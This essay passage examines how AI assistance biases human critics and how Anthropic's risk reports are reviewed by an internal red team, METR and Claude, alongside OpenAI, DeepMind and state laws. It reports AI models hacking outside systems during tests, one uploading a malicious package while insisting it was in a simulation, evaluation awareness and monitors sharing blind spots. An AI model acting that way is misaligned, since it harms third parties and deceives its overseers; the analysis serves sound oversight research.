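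*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether it matters when doctors consult a model. The trial gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases each. Those who could consult a customised GPT-4 from the start scored 85 per cent on average. The others scored 75 per cent alone and 82 per cent after consulting it. The gap between 85 and 82 could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who consulted the model from the start scored about 9 points higher.

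The trial gives no reason to make doctors answer first for the sake of accuracy, at least when the model alone scores nearly 90 per cent. It did not measure whether the doctors' remaining mistakes were also the model's, which a committee would need to know before counting the doctor and the model as two opinions.

The trial also found that the model anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the model listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. If the professor shows a model her conclusions and it agrees, that is very little evidence that they are right.

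AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they can't tell. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent with it. When money was at stake, the rate with advice rose only to 7 per cent. Losing this willingness is a serious problem in a reviewer, because "I can't tell from this table whether crashed runs counted as passes" may be the most useful sentence the professor could write.

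### Reading only a summary

A summary can be accurate throughout and still lead to the wrong decision. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) examined model-written summaries of companies' quarterly filings and earnings calls. Some led to a different financial decision from the one the full text supported, often because the model had left out context that qualified a fact. A summary of the safety report might correctly give the pass rate as 97 per cent but omit the footnote that runs with no output counted as passes.

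The professor can't object to a footnote she doesn't know about, even if she is free to disagree with the verdict. Suppose she catches 90 per cent of fatal flaws when she has the evidence, but the summary keeps the evidence for only half of them. She will then catch 45 per cent. If the chance of a fatal flaw was 20 per cent at the outset, it would still be about 12 per cent after she approved, compared with 2 per cent if she had read everything. A second professor with the same summary would hardly help. Even if the two worked separately, 50.5 per cent of the flaws would get past both of them, compared with 55 per cent for one professor alone.

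Reading the sources after an AI summary can undo some of the summary's influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people customer reviews and an AI summary of them, for products such as a camera and a dog leash. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their verdict. The summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and could displace an opinion formed from the summary. Participants called the reviews more helpful, but often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. Professional reviewers might do better, because they have more reason to read closely than someone shopping for such products.

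Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made polarised online discussions look balanced. A summary of the staff's comments could blur the engineer's objection in the same way.

Summaries do not always save time either. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. When an AI highlighted passages in the original, the students finished 30 per cent sooner with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that the chair should send the professor the full report with passages highlighted, rather than a summary.

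### Drafting the dissent with the proposal's model

If five critics all draft their objections with the same model, each may write a better memo while the committee hears fewer different objections. Doshi and Hauser reported an early result of this kind in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers could get ideas from GPT-4, but those stories resembled one another more than stories written without AI.

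*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews later evidence that using the same models also narrows people's language and reasoning. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026), people wrote metaphors and an AI polished their explanations. The polishing made the wording more alike, but the ideas kept their variety. The researchers also had three models write metaphors while playing a range of people, and every simulated group was less varied than every human one. Asking one model to play five critics is therefore probably a poor substitute for asking five people.

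Even if the professor finds her own objections and uses a model only to improve the prose, a chair who reads the polished memo may mistake a mild doubt for firm opposition. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs on political questions with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were which. Writers seemed more opinionated and more competent to readers when they had used AI.

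Drafting with a model from the beginning is riskier. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced much of the work of coming up with ideas. The writers did not notice the AI's influence, and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A professor who works like this will consider whichever objections the model suggests. If the model missed the crashed runs when it helped write the report, it may well miss them again.

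There is less field evidence on critics, and so far it shows little harm. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at ICML, another large machine learning conference. The trial randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that let them use models to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale.

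The trial could easily have missed a modest effect, because the two groups behaved more alike than their instructions implied. Detection software classed 48 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent under the other policy. Reviewers can also start making the same mistakes without any change in the average score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) lists the effect of AI help on the diversity of reviewers' opinions as a question that still needs study.

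*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared mistakes among forecasters on the website Metaculus. It examined 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. After allowing for everyone moving towards the truth, Spiro found that the crowd's forecasts did not move significantly towards those of three AI models. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

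### Explanations, citations and warnings

Having a model explain its advice may not protect people from its errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

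Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easily people can check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A list of run numbers would meet that condition, unlike three paragraphs on why the testing was thorough.

Citations are easier to check than arguments, but they can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported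 the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so the sources may not have caused all of that difference. A doctor who found a wrong answer plausible may also have read its sources generously. Even so, a professor who only checks that the cited logs match the model's claim could miss the logs that contradict it.

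There is less evidence that warnings help. Röttger and colleagues told writers how AI had distorted their opinions, and the writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text. Everett and colleagues reminded every doctor in their study that the model could be wrong, but scores on the diagnosis and next steps still fell in 8 per cent of cases after doctors consulted it. The study had no comparison group that went without the reminder, so we can't tell whether scores would have fallen in more cases without it.

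### Safeguards and their costs

The chair can ask the professor to hand in a sealed judgement, with her verdict, her reasons and her estimate of the chance of a fatal flaw, before she sees anything a model has written about the report. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used more than 41,000 existing human judgements to test a similar arrangement on ten sets of cases, including medical diagnoses and fake videos. A person and an AI answered separately. If they agreed, their answer stood, and if not, a second person broke the tie. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

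A release committee should copy this arrangement's practice of having the person and the AI answer separately, but not its rule that agreement settles the matter. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice, partly because nobody looks further when a person and the AI make the same mistake. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), by the same team, shows that the benefit also shrinks as human and AI errors become more alike.

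A sealed judgement takes extra time and may also make the professor stubborn. In Berger and colleagues' data, when people answered first and the AI then disagreed, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time if it was correct, but switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time if the AI was correct. Making people think first also does not always prevent deference. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three techniques for slowing people down reduced the AI's influence.

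The sealed copy is useful even if the professor later gives in, because the chair can compare her two versions. After consulting a model, she could add objections freely but would have to explain any she withdrew. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) describes how ICLR tried a similar order in 2025, sending reviewers AI feedback only after they had written a review. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that 27 per cent of those who received feedback revised their reviews, and that blind evaluators found the revised reviews more informative.

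The main drawback of direct access to raw evidence is the time it takes to read. Worledge and colleagues studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where a file runs to about 55 pages. Trained research assistants took 14 minutes to check a case against detailed guidelines, while the court's attorneys had an average of four minutes. Test logs can be far longer than these files. If the professor can't read them all, she should choose a random sample herself, because a sample picked by the model or the staff could leave out the same runs that the summary omits.

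Disclosure means stating which passages a model wrote or summarised, which model it was, and whether the critic had reached a view before using it. Readers can't work this out for themselves. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that people could not reliably distinguish human-written research abstracts from those a model had written or edited. Kim, Deng and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers describe how they used a model, for example to check a particular theorem. If all five critics disclose that they worked from the same summary, the chair knows not to count them as five separate readings.

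A form takes only minutes to fill in, but some people will not do so honestly. In an anonymous survey after the ICML trial, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted that they had used a model. The conference had hidden instructions in the papers to make models insert telltale phrases, but these caught only about 1.5 per cent of reviews under the ban. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers by the 398 offending reviewers who were also authors. NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference, designed an experiment in which some reviewers can consult a model through an interface built into OpenReview, an online platform for peer review, and the organisers log every exchange. The logs give a fuller account than a form, but they don't record what a reviewer does in another window.

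Labels can also influence readers for the wrong reasons. In *LLM or Human?*, 55 per cent of readers who were told how each abstract was written chose the one a model had edited, while readers who had to guess showed no clear preference. So the chair may want to read the objections before the form.

### When a critic without a model is worth having

The remaining safeguard is to have at least one critic who uses no model. The objection is that such a critic may miss more, and the evidence for this is strong. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, 66 law students reviewed court files, and those with an AI assistant that quoted the original documents were 6 per cent more accurate and 26 per cent faster. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that both human screeners overlooked a relevant study that both models found. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a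 machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that the researchers had inserted.

If the committee can have only one critic, the professor should therefore use a model. But if the committee will have a model review the report anyway, she may be more useful working without one. Suppose there are 100 possible fatal flaws and the model finds 60. If she reads its review first, she finds those 60 and only 10 of the other 40, because she is less inclined to look for flaws it doesn't mention. Without it, she finds 45, made up of 27 of the model's 60 and 18 of the other 40. Her assisted review is much better on its own, with 70 flaws against 45. But the committee would learn of 78 flaws by combining the model's review with her unaided one, and still only 70 by combining it with her assisted one.

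These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much less carefully she looks for flaws the model didn't report. If she would find fewer than 10 of the other 40 flaws by herself, the committee should let her use the model. One professor could give the committee all 78 flaws if she first completes a thorough, sealed review of her own. She may be less thorough if she knows a model will check the report afterwards, and she can't do a sealed first review if she has already seen the model's findings.

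The critic who works without a model should be the person with the most relevant knowledge. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that model suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, so a specialist may lose little by working without a model. On the release committee, the engineer is a natural choice because he remembers the crashed runs. An outside reviewer with two days to search thousands of transcripts she has never seen would probably do better with a model, as long as it gives her run numbers she can look up.

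## How AI developers' risk decisions are challenged

Anthropic faces a real version of the release committee's problem every few months. Its staff write a Risk Report on the catastrophic harm its models could do, and two executives decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. Since 2025, a team of Anthropic employees, the outside nonprofit METR and the company's model Claude have each reviewed assessments of this kind and found real faults. The reviewers had no power to stop a release, and the models were already in use, at least inside the company, when the reviews took place.

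### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months and sets out four steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
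3. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release should go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and who choose some of its directors.

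The third step gives the criticism to the people who decide, which many dissent rules fail to do. But as with Schlesinger's memorandum to Kennedy, nobody has to reply. The board and the Trust normally see the criticism only after the decision. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's reasons for going ahead depend heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose much of the same risk anyway.

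One argument for denying critics a veto is that if a Risk Report could block a release, its writers would face more pressure to make it reassuring and hide bad news. Anthropic's August 2026 report does contain plenty of bad news. But this argument applies only to the people who write the report, and doesn't justify executives deciding before an outside critic has read it.

Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer go to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it also published a procedure for asking informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). These channels cover rule-breaking, so an engineer who thinks colleagues followed every rule but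 misjudged the evidence has to rely on the second step, and on getting access to the evidence. The policy used to promise the unredacted report to everyone with regular clearance, but since July it has guaranteed it to at least 200 employees.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. A report is significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust judges that outsiders could not assess its conclusions from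 the public version. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold needs no outside review.

Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, whether or not it meets those conditions. The Trust had not requested one when the August report appeared, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who examined the report at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the Trust should request a review next time.

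Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid, so a firm whose income depends entirely on AI companies would not qualify. Neither the organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see everything Anthropic can legally show them and may publish anything that isn't confidential.

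The review does not have to happen before the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Executives approve the report before it reaches the board, so the comments could appear five weeks after the decision they concern. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

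### The internal Stress-Testing Team

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, set up the Alignment Stress-Testing Team in January 2024 as a standing red team for the company's safety work. Its job is to find ways that Anthropic's methods for making models behave as intended, and its tests of those methods, could fail.

In 2025 the team reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work or otherwise act against its developers' wishes. Anthropic gave the team and METR all the text it had redacted from the public version, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Their feedback led to some edits, but Anthropic published the report without waiting for everyone to agree, and released both reviews with it. The team also had access to the text redacted from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

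The internal team has a great advantage in its access to the evidence, because its members know which logs exist and whom to ask about them. But they depend on Anthropic for pay and promotion, and they may have absorbed the same assumptions as the people they criticise, as Janis feared loyal group members would. Publishing their review of the pilot partly made up for this, since anyone could compare it with METR's.

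The team has no veto. The scaling policy doesn't mention the team, so Anthropic could collect the required internal criticism from someone else. The Catholic Church's 1983 reform left a similar gap.

### METR's first reviews

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to their models. In its review of the 2025 pilot, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but criticized parts of the argument.

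METR reached a similar verdict in its March 2026 review of the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe made possible by the model's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement concerned evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

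Later events suggest METR was right to be suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody noticed it until August, so neither Anthropic's February report on that model nor METR's review could consider it.

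METR had also been partly reassured by Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident. That was reasonable, though the January incident, which happened in a test, shows that a model can do something serious without anyone finding out for months. This makes a few weeks without a known incident less reassuring.

For this review, METR had the unredacted report, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's review. The draft may have saved METR time and shown it where to look, but it makes METR's agreement with the internal critics harder to count as a second opinion. METR could have avoided this by writing down its own conclusions before reading the draft, as the inspector general recommended for FBI fingerprint examiners.

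### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it did not

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. The danger is that AI could speed up technical research, including research on AI itself, so much that people can't cope with the results. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Opus 4.6.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

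METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but by May it had other evidence. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research of this kind, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field.

A reviewer asked only to approve or reject the rating would have had to approve it, and the faults in the argument might never have come up. A committee should therefore ask a critic separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the report shows that it is. The distinction matters because Anthropic could next use the same weak survey to assess a much more capable model.

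METR's agreement also doesn't mean that the executives were justified in February. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared after Anthropic released the model, and existed partly because of the release. A review after a decision can draw on how things turned out, but doing so makes it a weaker test of how well people decided.

Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response. METR published one review of the original version and another of the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the first. Publishing both reviews keeps the objections on record after Anthropic has fixed some of the faults, so readers can see what the criticism changed. The Church's old files of objections and replies kept a similar record.

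### More access and more redaction

METR's next review rested on much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part of the August report about models acting against their developers' intentions. They had only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. They say that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect what readers see, because they can't know about a review that a company has suppressed.

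Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could say where material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

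The reason for the redactions is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a company accelerates its research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions make METR's review less useful to others, who have to trust METR on much of the argument. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The same high level of access produced the most important disagreement so far. In August Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold also helps determine when outside review is required. If the models had crossed it, Anthropic's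 mistaken conclusion could have let the company skip a review that its own policy requires. METR's review went ahead because Anthropic invited it, which another company, or Anthropic in other circumstances, might not have done.

Anthropic also controls the wording of the threshold. It revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. Under the new wording, a company has not crossed the threshold if AI makes its research dramatically faster but other obstacles keep overall progress at the old pace. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which seems a sensible aim. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever crossing it looks harmless, but he also expects them to act on an obvious danger that their rules miss. His first prediction is a problem for even an independent critic, who can show that a company has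 crossed a threshold only if the threshold stays the same.

### Claude reviews the August report

Before publishing its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked Claude whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much. Claude finished in 24 minutes, less time than either of the other two critics had. The report prints the result at the end of its chapter on misalignment, the tendency of a model to act in ways its developers did not intend.

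The Next Web describes the review. It opens with a conflict of interest, that a Claude model is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It calls the section candid and largely faithful, then makes three criticisms:

- One passage is "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the report relies, had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training.
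- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how its models behave, though it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

Claude's review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about the overall rating, saying the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's report said that the arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the company had chosen the higher rating because of uncertainty, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a cautious consensus.

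This information is valuable, and Anthropic's policy would not otherwise have made it public, because it sends internal criticism only to the executives, the board and the Trust. It would be more valuable if the people who disagreed had explained why. Claude could report that there had been an argument, but its summary is a poor substitute for the dissenters themselves, who can answer questions and keep pressing their objections.

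Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it published the report anyway. It deserves credit for printing criticism it could have deleted. But a review that arrives too late to change the text mostly serves as a record. The critic needs only 24 minutes, so it could have reviewed the first draft.

Those 24 minutes also limit how much weight Claude's approval deserves. The attack on HAWK took a Claude model about 60 hours, and in the work on AES, Claude gave up early until people pressed it to look for something difficult. Anthropic's staff could check each of the three criticisms against the company's records, but the value of the words "largely faithful" depends on how hard Claude searched.

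Claude's review also covered only one chapter, and according to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure was in another. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and METR's reviews that spring dealt with sabotage and automated research. It makes sense to divide a report among specialists, but someone also has to check what the whole report omits.

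### One model family at every stage

Claude models also produce much of the evidence that Anthropic's reports rely on. Mowshowitz's account of the August report mentions two Claude models that monitor how Anthropic's staff and their AI agents use Claude. One of them also checks changes to the company's code, and a third model looks for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. If these models share a mistaken assumption about what dangerous behaviour looks like, several safeguards can fail at once. If Claude then reviews a report based on their results, it may miss the error because it makes the same assumption.

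The search for misuse on the contractors' platforms illustrates the problem. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the eleven months, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

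Reading those 92 conversations shows how often Sonnet raised a false alarm, but not what it missed. Reading a random sample of the others would hardly help, because if one conversation in a million were dangerous, a sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain none. A better test would be to plant dangerous conversations among the harmless ones and count how many Sonnet catches.

Anthropic's search for hacking incidents had a similar weakness. In July, AI agents searched for test transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, which led the company to three incidents. The agents missed a whole set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. One of these contained a fourth incident. METR's involvement therefore helped uncover a serious error before METR had reviewed anything, because Anthropic's staff had to go back to the raw material.

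Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first looked for direct signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. This found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The first stage is an improvement because it doesn't depend on whether Claude finds a transcript suspicious. Finding all four known incidents is weaker evidence that the search misses little, since a search that catches only 80 per cent of such incidents would find all four 41 per cent of the time.

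Replacing one of the Claude models with a rival's would probably reduce the shared errors only a little, because Kohli, Chen and others found small differences within and between model families. Anthropic would gain more from using different methods, planted cases, and people who read transcripts that no model has selected. A worse problem is that AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's policy recommends that companies consider this possibility once AI can automate research. A Claude model would be a poor choice to investigate it alone.

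### How independent the three critics are

The table rates each critic on the five senses of independence. The ratings are rough judgements based on the published terms of each review.

| Independence of | Stress-Testing Team | METR | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Weak: Anthropic pays its members | Fairly strong, though it needs Anthropic's cooperation | Weak: Anthropic trains and sells it |
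| Appointment | Weak: Anthropic hires and can dismiss them | Partial: Anthropic invites it and agrees the terms | Weak: Anthropic chose the model and wrote the request |
| Information | Strong | Weak in October 2026, strong in November | Strong, but used for only 24 minutes |
| Method | Partial: it tries to break the company's methods | Fairly strong: it also runs its own tests | Partial: it compared the draft with internal records |
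| Error | Unknown, probably weak | Unknown, probably the best of the three | Unknown, probably weak |

METR is the best overall, but its access has varied so much that readers learn little from seeing its name on a review. They need to know which documents METR saw, whether Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and how much Anthropic redacted. METR states all of this at the top of its recent reviews.

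Unlike an employee, Claude has no salary or career to protect, and it criticised the report openly. But Anthropic decides how to train it, and training could unintentionally make a model gentler with its developer's work. Anthropic's self-preference tests on earlier Claude models are mildly reassuring, though they measured how the models scored an agent's work rather than how they criticised the company.

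The last row matters most, and all three entries are guesses. Anthropic could replace them with measurements by testing all three critics on the same planted flaws.

### METR's investigation of the hacking incidents

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it planned to have METR independently review the hacking incidents, and in September it announced an agreement for the work. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. The reviews it published in October and November concern the August Risk Report and the speed of Anthropic's research.

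Why the incidents happened is a real question for METR to settle. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make that evidence even clearer, the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Because the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, outsiders can test its explanation of that case without waiting for METR.

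METR has not finished its work on the other cases, and Anthropic can keep training and releasing models in the meantime. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether it would pause comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished. The office pointed out that OpenAI, after an incident of its own, had isolated the model involved and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic's scaling policy does not require such a pause.

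### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has an internal critic much like Anthropic's, with a more powerful body above it. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of employees examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The company's leaders may accept or reject the recommendation. A Safety and Security Committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it.

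When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a stronger role for the safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The committee can order safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. None of Anthropic's three critics has comparable power. However, the power to halt a release is useful only if the committee hears the objections, and it depends largely on OpenAI's staff for those.

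OpenAI employees can report suspected breaches of the company's Preparedness Framework, and can ask for a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation. The framework does not promise to publish disagreements within the group. In 2025, METR and others reviewed how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss models for dangerous uses, and OpenAI responded in writing, listing which recommendations it had adopted and which it had not. Anyone can download and keep these models, so changes made after release would not have fixed the copies people already had.

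Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council may review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. These councils are closer to the decision-makers than METR is to Anthropic's executives, and they can act before a release. But their members work for the company, and the framework has no procedure for publishing or appealing a member's dissent.

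Outside evaluators have begun to assess several companies together. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's work, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Evaluators can more easily notice that a company lacks a safeguard another has when they compare companies than when they review a single report.

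### What state law requires

The companies adopted most of these arrangements voluntarily, so they could abandon them at any time. Three American states have begun to require some forms of scrutiny.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside evaluators, and follow what they have published, but it does not require an independent audit. It also protects employees who tell the authorities, or a manager who can deal with the problem, about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on what is being done to anyone who has used it, and brief directors and officers every quarter.

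These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The release committee's engineer might qualify, but a colleague in sales who saw the same crashed runs would not. A concern such as "some runs crashed and I don't know how the model counted them" also probably doesn't amount to a specific and substantial danger. The law is better suited to someone who has already established that a report is wrong than to someone who wants the company to check it.

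New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act does not require independent audits or create a reporting channel for employees, who must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

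Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Employees there can also use a general whistleblower law similar to New York's. How much the audits achieve will depend on what auditors have to check. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its scaling policy's procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. An Illinois auditor with an equally narrow task could confirm that a company collected criticism of its report and sent it to the right people, without assessing whether any of the criticism was correct.
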